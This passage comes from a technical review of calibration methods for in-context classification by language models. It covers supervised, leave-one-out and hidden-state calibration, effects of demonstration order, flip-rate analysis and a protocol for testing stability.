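Linear probe calibration outperforms contextual calibration by three to five points on average. With eight demonstrations, Llama-2 gained less, going from 79.4% uncorrected to 81.2%. Because the fit rewards accurate probabilities, the method can also improve statistical calibration. For GPT-J without demonstrations, it reduced expected calibration error on DBPedia from 0.271 to 0.050.

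The extra labelled examples could instead go into the prompt as more demonstrations. Abbas and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 XL, using four demonstrations and ten extra examples. On SST-2, adding the examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.9%, or to 75.9% with contextual calibration as well. Using them to fit the correction raised it to 86.2%. But on TREC, starting from eight demonstrations, the fitted correction scored 48.0%, barely more than the 47.2% from extra demonstrations with contextual calibration. A stronger model may make better use of a longer prompt. Llama-2's uncorrected average rose from 74.5% with four demonstrations to 79.4% with eight, which is most of the gain from fitting a correction.

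Most datasets needed fewer than 30 extra examples to reach their highest accuracy, and Subj needed only five. These counts probably understate what a new user would need, because choosing the settings also takes labelled data. Abbas and colleagues tuned the step size, the number of training passes and the number of examples for each experiment, and they tried several random seeds to find better demonstrations for the fitting prompts.

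### Using the demonstrations as training data

Gundem and colleagues' method, supervised calibration, needs no labels beyond those already in the prompt. For k demonstrations, it works like this:

1. Choose a number i smaller than k and build a short prompt from i of the demonstrations.
2. Run this prompt on each demonstration left out, and record the log-odds and the true label.
3. Repeat with other selections and orders of i demonstrations.
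4. Fit a slope and an offset for each class by logistic regression.
5. Do the same for other values of i. For a new input, average the corrected probabilities over many short prompts of each size.

Four demonstrations produce 60 rows of training data this way, but all of them come from the same four texts. To limit overfitting, Gundem and colleagues penalize corrections that give the same text different probabilities under different short prompts. They also limit the angle between the pair (b, a) and (0, 1), which stands for the uncorrected model. For two classes, the limit is 20 degrees if the model gets at least 90% of the left-out rows right, 45 degrees from 70% to 90%, and 90 degrees from 50% to 70%. Below 50% there is no limit, so the slope a can become negative only if the model gets more of these rows wrong than right.

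However, leaving examples out can itself make a model look reversed. If there are two Positive and two Negative demonstrations, leaving out a Positive one gives the prompt a Negative majority, so a model with strong majority label bias will answer Negative. Likewise, it will answer Positive when a Negative one is left out. It gets every left-out example wrong, so the fit learns a negative slope even if the model doesn't have the task backwards. Gundem and colleagues' ablations don't test for this.

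They ran the method on nine datasets with three models of about seven billion parameters each. The table shows average macro-F1 with eight demonstrations, and average accuracy with four demonstrations on the seven datasets that have at most four classes.

| Model | F1 with 8, uncorrected | F1 with 8, batch | F1 with 8, supervised | Accuracy with 4, uncorrected | Accuracy with 4, batch | Accuracy with 4, supervised |
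|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 47.0 | 60.9 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 74.7 | 70.6 |
| Llama-2 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Mistral | 61.9 | 60.2 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 |

Supervised calibration clearly outperforms the other methods with eight demonstrations. With four, it has the highest average F1 for every model but doesn't have the highest average accuracy for any of them, and Mistral is most accurate without any correction.

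Supervised calibration's results also vary more between sets of demonstrations. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, Qwen2 with eight demonstrations averaged an F1 of 57.1 with supervised calibration and 38.9 with batch calibration, with standard deviations of 19.3 and 3.0. On hateful tweets with four demonstrations, supervised calibration lowered Mistral's F1 from 54.5 to 37.4, with a standard deviation of 16.4.

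The main evidence for reversing the boundary comes from SST-5, which has five classes. With eight demonstrations, supervised calibration raised Qwen2's accuracy from 24.3% to 43.5%, while a version with every slope fixed at 1 reached only 22.3%. For "negative" against "very negative", the average slope was −0.19 and the average offset was −1.29. A slope so close to zero mostly discards the model's score instead of reversing it, so "negative" would win only if the model's original log-odds for it against "very negative" were below −6.8.

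The slope isn't always necessary on this dataset either. Contextual calibration, which only shifts the scores, gave Llama-2 50.1% accuracy and Mistral 54.2%, compared with 45.9% and 48.5% from supervised calibration. But supervised calibration had much better F1 scores, because its accuracy was more even across the classes.

Some of its advantage must also come from averaging over many short prompts, which the other methods in the comparison don't do. The version with fixed slopes already beat them on Subj.

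### Better priors from the demonstrations

Labelled demonstrations can also improve the offset without fitting a slope. Reif and Schwartz developed a method for this after testing existing corrections on their 279 tasks and ten models. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped most when there were few or no demonstrations, but it mostly failed on instruction-tuned models when there were eight or more.

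They also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, with 16 labeled examples per task. It improved performance far more than either calibration method and lowered RSD, their measure of uneven accuracy between classes, though RSD remained fairly high. BiasScore, which they compute from average probabilities, went up. Label bias remained after every existing method they tested.

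Reif and Schwartz suspected that the dummy inputs were partly to blame, because instruction-tuned models have seen few inputs like "N/A" or strings of random words in training. Their leave-one-out calibration uses the demonstrations instead:

1. Remove one demonstration from the prompt and keep the others in order.
2. Give the model the removed text as its input and record the label probabilities.
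3. Repeat this for all k demonstrations.
4. Average the probabilities within each true class, then average the class results to get the prior.
5. Divide by the prior, as in contextual calibration.

If the demonstration stayed in the prompt, the model could copy its label. Averaging by class first, as in BiasScore, accounts for unbalanced demonstrations and protects against the false reversal described above. Removing a Positive example from a balanced prompt makes the model lean towards Negative, and removing a Negative one has the opposite effect, so the two leans cancel in the average.

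With eight or sixteen demonstrations, leave-one-out calibration clearly beat contextual and domain-context calibration on performance and on both bias measures. It performed nearly as well as LoRA and left less bias. With only four demonstrations, it was often about as good as the next-best calibration method. RSD fell from about 0.4 before correction to a level that Reif and Schwartz call "still considerable"; they chart the reduction but don't list the values.

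Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, use nearly the same procedure against a different problem. They found that the subject matter of demonstrations can influence the answer even when the labels and their order stay the same. They gave GPT-J four news articles, one from each class, and asked it to classify an article about video games. The right answer was "technology", but the model answered "business" when most of the demonstrations related to business and "sports" when most related to sport.

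The demonstration shortcut is a model's reliance on the meaning of the demonstration texts instead of their pairing with labels. On a balanced test set, the average probability of "technology" was 0.28 with demonstrations that leaned towards technology and 0.18 with those that leaned towards sport.

Their method, in-context calibration, runs each demonstration twice with the other demonstrations as its prompt, once as written and once with its words shuffled. If Pᵢ(c) and Rᵢ(c) are the resulting probabilities of label c, the prior is:

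p₀(c) = (1/k) Σᵢ [ λ · Pᵢ(c) + (1 − λ) · Rᵢ(c) ]

The method then divides by this prior as usual. Setting λ to 1 gives the leave-one-out prior without averaging by class. Jang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so eight demonstrations require 16 extra runs per prompt.

They tested it on 27 datasets, using the usual labels and then arbitrary numbers as labels, so that the model had to learn the labels' meaning from the demonstrations. These are GPT-J's average macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

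| Method | Usual labels | Arbitrary numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Demonstrations as written only (λ = 1) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled demonstrations only (λ = 0) | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| "N/A" in place of the shuffled texts | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Most of the gain remains without any shuffling, which supports the leave-one-out approach. On entailment tasks, shuffling slightly lowered F1, to 0.49 compared with 0.51 for λ = 1, probably because it destroys the relation between the two sentences.

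Jang and colleagues also tested permuted labels, where sports articles had the label "world", for example, and their method beat the other calibration methods. The results don't show that the correction makes a model learn a new task from its demonstrations. A prior can only weaken an average pull towards some labels, which gives more influence to whatever the model did learn.

### Classifying from internal states

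Let h be the last hidden state, the final-layer vector that the model converts into next-token probabilities, and let E_c be the model's output vector for the label word c. The two-class log-odds are:

m = h · (E₊ − E₋)

Classifying by label probabilities reduces the thousands of numbers in the model's internal vector to one, which measures position along a single direction. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, argue that this direction isn't guaranteed to separate the classes well, because people choose the label words by hand. Rescaling the label probabilities can't recover information that the vector holds in other directions.

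They make this precise with an error bound. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the distributions of the score x for two equally common classes. Even the best possible rule must get the less likely class wrong at every x, so:

error rate ≥ ½ ∫ min( p₁(x), p₂(x) ) dx

The integral is the area where the two curves overlap. If this area is 0.4, no rule based on that score alone can have an error rate below 20%, whatever its slope and offset. For GPT-2 XL, Cho and colleagues found that the overlap was consistently large with scores based on label words and much smaller with their own method, hidden calibration.

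Hidden calibration starts from labeled inputs, each in a prompt with demonstrations. It averages the last hidden states for each class to get a center h̄_c, and then gives a new input the label of the nearest center. With two classes, the input is Positive if:

h · (h̄₊ − h̄₋) > ½ ( ‖h̄₊‖² − ‖h̄₋‖² )

The boundary is still straight, with a threshold, but its direction now depends on labelled data rather than on the choice of label words.

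Cho and colleagues tested hidden calibration on six models with up to 34 billion parameters and ten datasets, using 16 labeled inputs per class. It improved macro-F1 by roughly 20% over the strongest alternative. For OPT-2.7B with four demonstrations, the gain over no correction was 38.8 points on restaurant reviews (standard error 2.3) and 11.8 points on tweet sentiment (standard error 3.6).

The label-word methods in this comparison were contextual, domain-context and batch calibration. None of them fits a slope to labeled data, so some of the gain could come from having labels. To check, Cho and colleagues applied the same nearest-center rule to the probabilities of the model's entire vocabulary, using the same labels, and the hidden states still worked better. This supports their argument about hidden states, but it doesn't show how much better they are than linear probe or supervised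 calibration.

### When to train a classifier instead

A few labelled examples are weak evidence of whether a model's predictions are reversed. A model that is right on 70% of inputs will get fewer than half of four random examples right about 8% of the time, and so look reversed. With sixteen examples, this happens about 3% of the time. Reusing the same texts in many short prompts doesn't reduce this risk, because it adds no new texts.

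In Gundem and colleagues' ablation, fitting without the two safeguards raised F1 from 0.634 to 0.695 but lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 72.9%. With both safeguards, accuracy was 78.8%. The standard errors of the fitted results were three to five points, so the accuracy differences are uncertain. Leave-one-out calibration is less risky for a user who has only the demonstrations' labels, because it can't reverse the model's ranking.

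Like a label prior, the fit is specific to one prompt, so the user has to repeat it when the demonstrations change. Even the centers of hidden calibration don't transfer well. On restaurant reviews, centers from prompts with one demonstration improved results by only 18.0 points on prompts with four, less than half the gain from matching centers. Exchanging centers between restaurant and laptop reviews still gave gains of 21 to 29 points, but exchanging them between financial news and other texts changed F1 by −4 to +9 points.

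Supervised calibration takes the longest to run. With eight demonstrations, the simpler methods classified 256 inputs in about 11 seconds. Supervised calibration took 43 seconds with one short prompt at each of four sizes and 260 seconds with six at each size, after 490 seconds of preparation. Using just one five-demonstration prompt per input cut the time to about 11 seconds and kept most of the accuracy gain, according to Gundem and colleagues, but preparation still took 205 seconds.

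Linear probe calibration adds almost no time per input and needs only label probabilities. Hidden calibration also takes little compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors, which usually means running an open model.

With 16 labels per class, hidden calibration is already a small trained classifier, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it resembles a linear probe on the hidden states. Logistic regression on ordinary text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) is therefore also worth trying, with the same labels and a separate test set. The main experiments in these papers compare calibration with other corrections and sometimes with fine-tuning, so they don't show how many labels logistic regression would need to match it. If it does match the calibrated model, it takes less compute to run, and its predictions can't depend on the order of demonstrations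 because it doesn't use any.

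## Checking whether corrected predictions are stable

A correction can even out the predicted labels while the model's answers to the same inputs still change whenever the demonstrations are reordered. Most tests of calibration report accuracy averaged over prompts, which doesn't reveal this instability. How much a correction can stabilize predictions depends on whether reordering shifts the model's scores for all inputs in the same direction or changes how the inputs rank relative to each other.

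### What an offset removes

Take two classes and a fixed set of demonstrations. The model's log-odds of Positive for input x under order k can be split into three parts:

m_k(x) = s(x) + b_k + e_k(x)

Here s(x) depends only on the input, and b_k is the shift that order k adds to every input's log-odds. The remainder, e_k(x), is an interaction, meaning an effect of the order that differs between inputs. It averages to zero over the inputs because any nonzero average would be included in b_k. This split works for any table of log-odds, so it requires no assumptions about the model.

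With two labels, calibration by a dummy input or a batch average subtracts a single number from all the log-odds under a given order. If that number is exactly b_k, what remains is:

s(x) + e_k(x)

Correction doesn't change how inputs are ranked under each order, and an input's prediction still flips if e_k(x) puts its score above zero under one order and below zero under another.

Suppose four reviews have s = (2, 0.5, −0.5, −2). Order 1 has a shift of 1 and no interaction. Order 2 has a shift of −1 and interactions of (0, −0.8, 0.8, 0). The table shows the log-odds before and after exact removal of the shifts:

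| Review | True label | Order 1, before | Order 2, before | Order 1, after | Order 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Positive | 1.5 | −1.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | Negative | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Negative | −1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Before the correction, order 1 labels three of the four reviews Positive and order 2 labels one. Both orders score 75%, and reviews 2 and 3 flip between them. After the correction, both orders label two reviews Positive, so the label bias is gone. But reviews 2 and 3 still flip, and the two orders now score 100% and 50%. Mean accuracy stays at 75%. The flip rate and worst-case accuracy (the share of reviews that both orders label correctly) stay at 50%. The only measure of stability that changes is the spread in accuracy between the orders, which grows from 0 to 50 percentage points.

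The two reviews keep flipping because order 1 ranks review 2 above review 3 and order 2 reverses them. If the corrected log-odds had to exceed 1 for a Positive label, both orders would label only review 1 Positive, so no predictions would flip and both orders would score 75%. An offset can therefore reduce flips by moving the threshold away from inputs whose ranking changes between orders, but the predictions become skewed toward one label again. Even a threshold that makes every answer Negative gives a flip rate of zero.

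With more than two classes, the same split applies to the log-odds between any two labels. Using one offset for each label in each order removes the shifts between labels but leaves the interactions.

### Which flips disappear

For two orders, the condition for a flip is simple. Let s(x) now be the average of an input's two log-odds, so that the shifts are b and −b and the interactions are d(x) and −d(x). The input flips before the correction if

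|b + d(x)| > |s(x)|

and after exact removal of the shifts if

|d(x)| > |s(x)|

In the example, review 2 has an average of 0.1, a shift of 1 and an interaction of 0.4. Its prediction flips both before and after the correction, because 1.4 and 0.4 are both larger than 0.1. The prediction for a review with an average of 1.2 and the same shift and interaction would flip only before the correction.

The correction can also create flips. Suppose a review has an average of 0.5, a shift of 1 and an interaction of −0.8. Its log-odds are 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, so both orders label it Positive. Removing the shift, which had largely canceled the interaction, changes the log-odds to −0.3 and 1.3, so the two orders now give different labels.

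The variance that reordering causes in the log-odds splits in the same way, into the average of b_k² (1 for the four reviews) and the average of e_k(x)² (0.08). The shift accounts for 93% of the variance, but removing it prevents no flips because the small interactions affect the two reviews closest to the threshold. An offset may therefore not stabilize the predictions even when the shift accounts for most of the variance.

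### The dummy input has an order effect too

Exact removal is the best case. Contextual calibration reads the shift from a dummy input such as "N/A", whose log-odds under order k are s(N/A) + b_k + e_k(N/A). Subtracting them from a real input's log-odds leaves:

s(x) − s(N/A) + e_k(x) − e_k(N/A)

Subtracting the dummy input's log-odds removes the shift b_k but introduces the order's specific effect on the dummy. Suppose a new order raises the log-odds of real inputs by 0.3 on average and those of "N/A" by 1.3. After calibration, the log-odds of real inputs change by −1.0 on average, so the correction more than triples the size of the shift.

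Averaging over several dummy inputs helps if their interactions partly cancel. Batch calibration avoids this problem when every order uses the same batch, because the interactions average to zero over that batch by definition. It subtracts b_k exactly, along with the average of s(x), which is the same for every order. If the batches differ between orders, differences between their inputs introduce a new shift.

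### Demonstration orders with and without calibration

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) contains the most direct test of calibration against demonstration order. They tried all 24 orders of four film reviews, two from each class, on four sizes of GPT-2 and several sizes of GPT-3. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored above 90% with some orders but could be close to guessing with others. Larger models were steadier on film reviews but could still vary widely on other tasks. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on SST-2, the film-review task, and 7.3 on Subj.

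Most of the failing prompts produced highly unbalanced predicted labels, which suggests a large shift and makes calibration an obvious remedy. Lu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 using two-shot prompts, with the examples in every possible order. Accuracy rose a lot, but its variance remained high.

This result fits the limit on offsets, but it doesn't show that interactions were responsible. The dummy may have given a poor estimate of the shift, and Lu and colleagues didn't compare it with an exact one. They chart accuracy but don't count flips. Elsewhere in the paper, "four-shot" means four demonstrations in total. If "two-shot" means two, each set has only two orders, and much of the remaining variance could come from the choice of examples.

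Lu and colleagues also found that a good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Across the 24 orders, the rank correlation between the scores of the smallest and largest GPT-3 models was only 0.05. The order of the labels alone, such as Positive, Negative, Negative, Positive, didn't predict performance across models either, so a user can't look up one offset for a label sequence and apply it to every model. But we can't tell from these results whether order causes shifts or interactions, since each model could have its own shifts.

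Lu and colleagues' own remedy is to choose an order that gives balanced predictions:

1. Let the model write new examples after each of the 24 orders, and pool their texts without the labels.
2. Classify all these texts under each order.
3. Calculate the share p_v of texts that get each label v.
4. Rank the orders by the entropy of these shares, −Σ p_v log p_v, which is highest when the labels are evenly split.

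They call this score global entropy. The table compares average performance over all orders with performance for orders selected using global entropy and for orders selected by an oracle that uses actual performance. Results are in percent, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Model and dataset | All orders | Global entropy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, SST-2 | 66.8 (10.8) | 81.8 (3.9) | 86.1 (1.5) |
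| GPT-2 1.5B, Subj | 59.7 (10.4) | 70.9 (6.0) | 79.9 (5.7) |
| GPT-2 1.5B, AGNews | 77.6 (7.3) | 83.9 (1.2) | 86.1 (0.7) |
| GPT-3 2.7B, SST-2 | 78.0 (10.7) | 80.2 (4.2) | 89.8 (0.7) |
| GPT-3 2.7B, AGNews | 72.9 (4.8) | 78.1 (1.9) | 81.3 (2.9) |

Selecting for balance improved the average in every row and usually lowered the spread by more than half, so unbalanced predictions were part of the problem. But the oracle still scored higher, by almost ten points for GPT-3 on SST-2, so balanced predictions don't identify the best order. In the worked example, both corrected orders have the highest possible entropy, even though one scores 100% and the other 50%.

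Using one selected order also keeps the user from seeing labels flip, but some labels still depend on which order was selected.

### Corrections for label order

An offset seems better suited to label order. Suppose a model has a fixed bias of g in log-odds toward answering "1" rather than "2". This bias adds g to the log-odds of Positive when 1 means Positive, and subtracts g when the user swaps the numbers. A correction for each number can then remove the whole effect.

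Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on five datasets, as part of a larger comparison of debiasing methods. Without correction, reversing the numbers changed 12.7% of the answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over datasets and random draws of demonstrations, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Correction | Accuracy | Label-order flips |
|---|---|---|
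| Contextual calibration | −2.9 (4.7) | +3.3 (4.6) |
| PriDe | +0.9 (1.3) | +0.7 (1.5) |

The flip rate rose to about 16.0% with contextual calibration and 13.4% with PriDe. The standard deviations are larger than the average changes, so this isn't strong evidence that either method makes flips more common. But if the model had a fixed preference for certain numbers, we would expect both methods to reduce flips, and neither did.

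Both corrections were weaker than their original versions. For contextual calibration, Wang and colleagues used a single dummy input, "N/A", for each label order, whereas Zhao and colleagues had averaged over three. With only one dummy input, any effect of label order specific to that input carries over in full to the correction applied to every real input.

PriDe was applied using ten inputs and two label orders, natural and reversed. On a five-class scale, 3 means neutral in both orders, so reversing the labels can't separate a preference for the number 3 from a preference for neutral answers. Zheng and colleagues' full rotation avoids this problem, but reversal is equivalent to full rotation only when there are two classes.

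The interactions may also be large. A model might follow a reversed scale well for strongly worded reviews but return to the usual meaning of the numbers for mild ones. A fixed preference can't describe that pattern. To test whether the interactions are large, Wang and colleagues would need to compare their corrections with an exact offset calculated from the test inputs. They also didn't measure how often reordering the demonstrations flipped predictions after either correction, so their result doesn't show whether calibration reduces those flips.

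### The order of items judged together

Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, measured additive effects and interactions separately, but for the order of inputs rather than demonstrations. They studied language models as judges of text quality. One judge, Jev-1.13, scored 16 summaries of a news article in a single call, on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers changed the order of the summaries for each of 100 articles.

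The experiment used 32 orders of the summaries. The first 16 rotated the list one place at a time, so each summary occupied each position once. The other 16 rotated the reversed list in the same way. Additive position effects, which give every summary in a given position the same bonus or penalty, accounted for only 2.7% of the variance that order caused. Interactions between the order and the individual summary accounted for 93%.

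Summaries scored about 0.16 points lower when they came first. But adding 0.16 to the first summary's score to correct for this would leave nearly all of the variation.

Reversing the order also changed the rankings. Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.57 when the judge scored the same summaries in reverse order and 0.93 when it repeated the same order. If there were no ties, about 21% of the pairs swapped ranks after a reversal and about 3.5% after a repeat. On five other benchmarks, Yamamoto and Kuroki found correlations of 0.57 to 0.79 for reversed orders and 0.92 to 0.97 for repeats, so the order had an effect beyond noise each time.

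A second test is closer to subtracting a baseline. The researchers asked the judge for a score that gave more or less weight to a feature such as length, then subtracted its ordinary score from the same call. This removes any position effect shared by both scores. But the differences still depended on the order of the summaries. Their correlation was 0.68 between repeats of the same order and only 0.32 between different orders.

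This is the clearest evidence that an order effect can consist mostly of interactions, but it comes from one judge and one dataset. The judge sees several summaries in the same call, so a good one may make the next look worse. Demonstrations already have labels, and the same block of them usually precedes every test input, so more of their order effect could be a shift common to all inputs. The 93% is therefore not an estimate for demonstration order. It also doesn't translate directly into a flip rate, because the flip rate didn't fall in the worked example either, even though the proportions there were almost reversed.

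### Evidence that calibration does stabilize

Calibration clearly reduced the spread in many of Zhao and colleagues' tests, for example from 10.9 to 1.3 points on AGNews with four demonstrations. Both the order and the choice of examples contribute to that spread.

Accuracy also limits how many answers can have changed. If two prompts have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on the same inputs, their flip rate must satisfy:

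|a₁ − a₂| ≤ flip rate ≤ (1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂)

The lower limit holds because an input can't go from wrong to right without changing its predicted label. The upper limit is the sum of the error rates. For the two GPT-3 orders that scored 54.3% and 93.4% on film reviews, the flip rate must have been between 39.1% and 52.3%. If a correction raised both to 90%, no more than 20% of the answers could flip. So when some orders make a model give almost every input the same label, an effective correction has to remove many flips.

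For AGNews, the limits are less conclusive. A standard deviation of 10.9 points over five prompts means that the best and worst must have differed by about 20 points, so at least 20% of the answers changed between them. After calibration, two prompts at the average accuracy of 85.9% could still disagree on up to 28% of the answers. The improvement makes it likely that fewer answers change between prompts after calibration, but doesn't prove it.

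Zhou and colleagues report, from tests on RTE, that batch calibration is also robust to the order of the examples. It has the advantage of removing the shift exactly on its own batch. But their claim is about performance, and individual predictions can change with the order even when accuracy does not. The uncorrected PaLM 2-S scores about 80% on this task, and two orders that both score 80% could disagree on as many as 40% of the inputs.

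The best evidence on individual answers comes from a study of inserted text, not order. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes/no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They found that the passage changed the log-odds of "yes" in a fairly regular way:

m_with ≈ a · m_without + b

For the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, the slope a was 0.55, the offset b was −1.05, and the formula explained 90% of the variance. Log-odds of 1 became −0.5, which flipped the answer from yes to no, while log-odds of 4 fell to 1.15 and the answer stayed yes. The flips were concentrated among answers whose original log-odds were close to zero.

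To reverse the effect, the researchers estimated a and b on one part of the data, then subtracted b and divided by a on the rest. These are LLaVA's results in percent, from a version of the prompt that presented the passage as possibly related to the image:

| Dataset | Flips with text | Flips after correction | Accuracy with text | Accuracy after correction | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
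| POPE | 16.6 | 6.1 | 78.0 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| AMBER | 29.2 | 13.6 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| MME | 30.2 | 12.6 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 78.7 |
| GQA | 36.3 | 14.8 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |

The correction removed more than half of the flips on every dataset. Values of a and b fitted only on POPE worked about as well on the other three datasets, cutting flips on GQA from 36.2% to 13.1%. The same kind of change therefore affected different tasks, at least in this model.

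The prompt here caused a large common shift, so the correction had more room to improve the predictions than it would with a smaller shift. In the paper's main comparison, by contrast, unrelated text changed only 2.3% of LLaVA's answers on POPE.

The slope also shows that some interactions are harmless. When the passage brings all log-odds closer together, strong answers move further than weak ones, which the three-part split counts as an interaction. But the ranking stays the same, so a single threshold can restore every answer. Dividing by a positive slope then changes only the model's confidence.

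The slope still matters for finding that threshold. With a = 0.55 and b = −1.05, an input with log-odds of 0 moves to −1.05, so the threshold should be −1.05. If the average log-odds without the passage are 1, the average shift is −1.5, and subtracting it would put the threshold at −1.5. Inputs that originally had log-odds between −0.82 and 0 would then wrongly change from no to yes.

Wang, Yao and colleagues fitted their correction using log-odds with and without the text, and did not need correct answers. A user could try the same approach with two demonstration orders by running some unlabeled inputs under both and fitting the second order's log-odds to the first's. The second order would then agree with the first more often, including where the first is wrong.

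### Why the results differ

A simple model shows how calibration can work well in one study and do little in another. Suppose the log-odds under each of two orders follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on zero after the correction. If ρ is the correlation between an input's log-odds under the two orders, the flip rate after exact removal of the shifts is:

flip rate = arccos(ρ) / π

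The table shows the flip rate before the correction for three differences between the orders' average log-odds, and after it:

| Correlation | Before, difference 0 | Before, difference 0.2 | Before, difference 1 | After, in each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 12% | 38% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 21% | 40% | 20% |

When the correlation is 0.95, exact calibration removes about three quarters of the flips if the averages differ by one standard deviation, but only about a sixth if they differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The number of remaining flips depends only on the correlation, and even at 0.95, 10% of answers still change after calibration.

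Real log-odds often form two clusters with few inputs in between, so these numbers could be too high for easy tasks. They still roughly match the image study, where correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 in a similar setting would imply flip rates of 10% to 17%, and the measured rates after correction were 6.1% to 14.8%.

On this account, calibration improved the early GPT-3 results so much because some prompts had very large shifts. Reif and Schwartz's results on majority label bias suggest that more recent models may have smaller shifts, which would leave calibration less to correct. The variance that Lu and colleagues still found after calibration, and the label-order flips that Wang and colleagues found unchanged, could come from interactions, poor estimates of the shift, or both. Neither study separates these causes, but a user who saves the log-odds can.

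The choice of measure also explains part of the disagreement. Zhao et al. and Zhou et al. judged stability mainly by accuracy, while Wang et al. judged it by how often predictions flipped.

### A test protocol

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, reviewed 415 papers on randomness in methods that learn from few labels. They warn that a method can appear to be the best because of one lucky run, and they argue for comparing whole distributions of results. For calibration, this means running the corrected and uncorrected versions on the same inputs, under the same orders, and with several sets of demonstrations:

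1. Choose what to reorder: the demonstrations, the label list or the answer options. Keep everything else fixed, and test each kind of order separately.
2. Pick the orders before looking at any results. Four demonstrations have only 24 orders, so a user can test them all. With more demonstrations, a random sample should include different label sequences.
3. Set aside labeled test inputs with known class shares. With 200 inputs and a flip rate of 20%, the standard error is almost 3 percentage points, so small improvements need more inputs.
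4. Run every input under every order and save the log-odds as well as the labels. Repeat one order as many times as there are orders, to measure the noise.
5. Estimate the correction separately for each order, using only data that would be available in practice. Apply it to the repeated runs too.
6. Compare label shares, mean accuracy, spread, flip rate and worst-case accuracy before and after the correction. Count how many inputs stopped flipping and how many started.
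7. As a diagnostic, subtract each order's average log-odds over the test inputs, which removes the shifts exactly. Count the flips again.
8. Repeat the test with several sets of demonstrations, and report the results for each set as well as the average.

The label shares and the flip rate together suggest what happened:

| Label shares after correction | Flip rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
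| Closer to the true shares | Lower | A common shift caused many of the flips |
| Closer to the true shares | Unchanged or higher | The orders rank inputs near the threshold differently |
| Further from the true shares | Higher | The estimate of the offset is poor |
| Further from the true shares | Lower | The threshold has moved to where few inputs lie |

The last case can look like success if the user checks only for flips, so the user should also check worst-case accuracy. A model that always answers Negative never flips, but it is right only half the time on a balanced test set.

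The seventh step shows whether a better estimate is worth looking for. If the exact shifts remove many more flips than the practical correction did, the user could try a larger batch or other dummy inputs. If most flips remain, the user can check the rank correlation between orders. When it is close to 1, the orders produce nearly the same ranking and mainly need better thresholds, which the user can fit on a separate sample. When it is clearly lower and noise doesn't account for the difference, no single offset per order can make the predictions both balanced and stable.

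## Outputs without usable label probabilities

A user can save the log-odds for every input only if the task has a fixed set of labels and the model returns their probabilities. Every correction described so far depends on both conditions, except hidden calibration, which needs the model's internal vectors instead. The other corrections don't work for summarization, because there is no list of possible summaries to estimate priors for. They also don't work with a hosted model that returns only the text of its answer, even if the model is just choosing between Positive and Negative.

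### Correcting the first token

Zhao and colleagues also applied contextual calibration to short generated answers, such as the name of the airline in a flight request. They corrected the probabilities of all possible first tokens, chose the most probable one, and let the model finish the answer without further correction. They considered this reasonable because the model's predictions on these tasks were highly deterministic after the first token. For example, once GPT-3 has written "american", it will almost certainly continue with "airlines".

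The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the right text, with standard deviations over five sets of demonstrations in parentheses.

| Text to extract | GPT-3 size | 1 demonstration, uncorrected | 1, corrected | 8 demonstrations, uncorrected | 8, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film director | 13B | 58.6 (21.4) | 72.8 (4.0) | 77.8 (0.5) | 77.8 (0.5) |
| Film genre | 13B | 47.3 (3.9) | 52.0 (7.9) | 59.0 (4.7) | 59.1 (4.8) |
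| Airline | 13B | 69.6 (17.4) | 71.8 (17.1) | 63.4 (4.6) | 64.5 (4.0) |
| Departure date | 13B | 97.9 (0.6) | 95.5 (4.6) | 98.8 (0.3) | 98.8 (0.3) |
| Departure date | 2.7B | 42.3 (28.8) | 65.6 (20.8) | 81.0 (8.8) | 88.3 (3.7) |

With eight demonstrations, the larger model gains almost nothing. The smaller model still gains seven points on departure dates.

Correcting the first token is enough when that token determines the answer, but it can't help when the competing answers start with the same token. If a model wrongly prefers "United States" to "United Kingdom", changing the probability of "United" doesn't affect the choice between them. In a longer text, the bias can also enter at any later word. Dividing every token's probability by a dummy prior would multiply together one ratio per token, which is why plain division failed on long labels. Zhao and colleagues left open-ended text to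 future work.

### Labels that follow reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probability of a label depends on that text as well as on the input. If r is the reasoning, the overall probability of label c is:

P(c | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(c | x, r)

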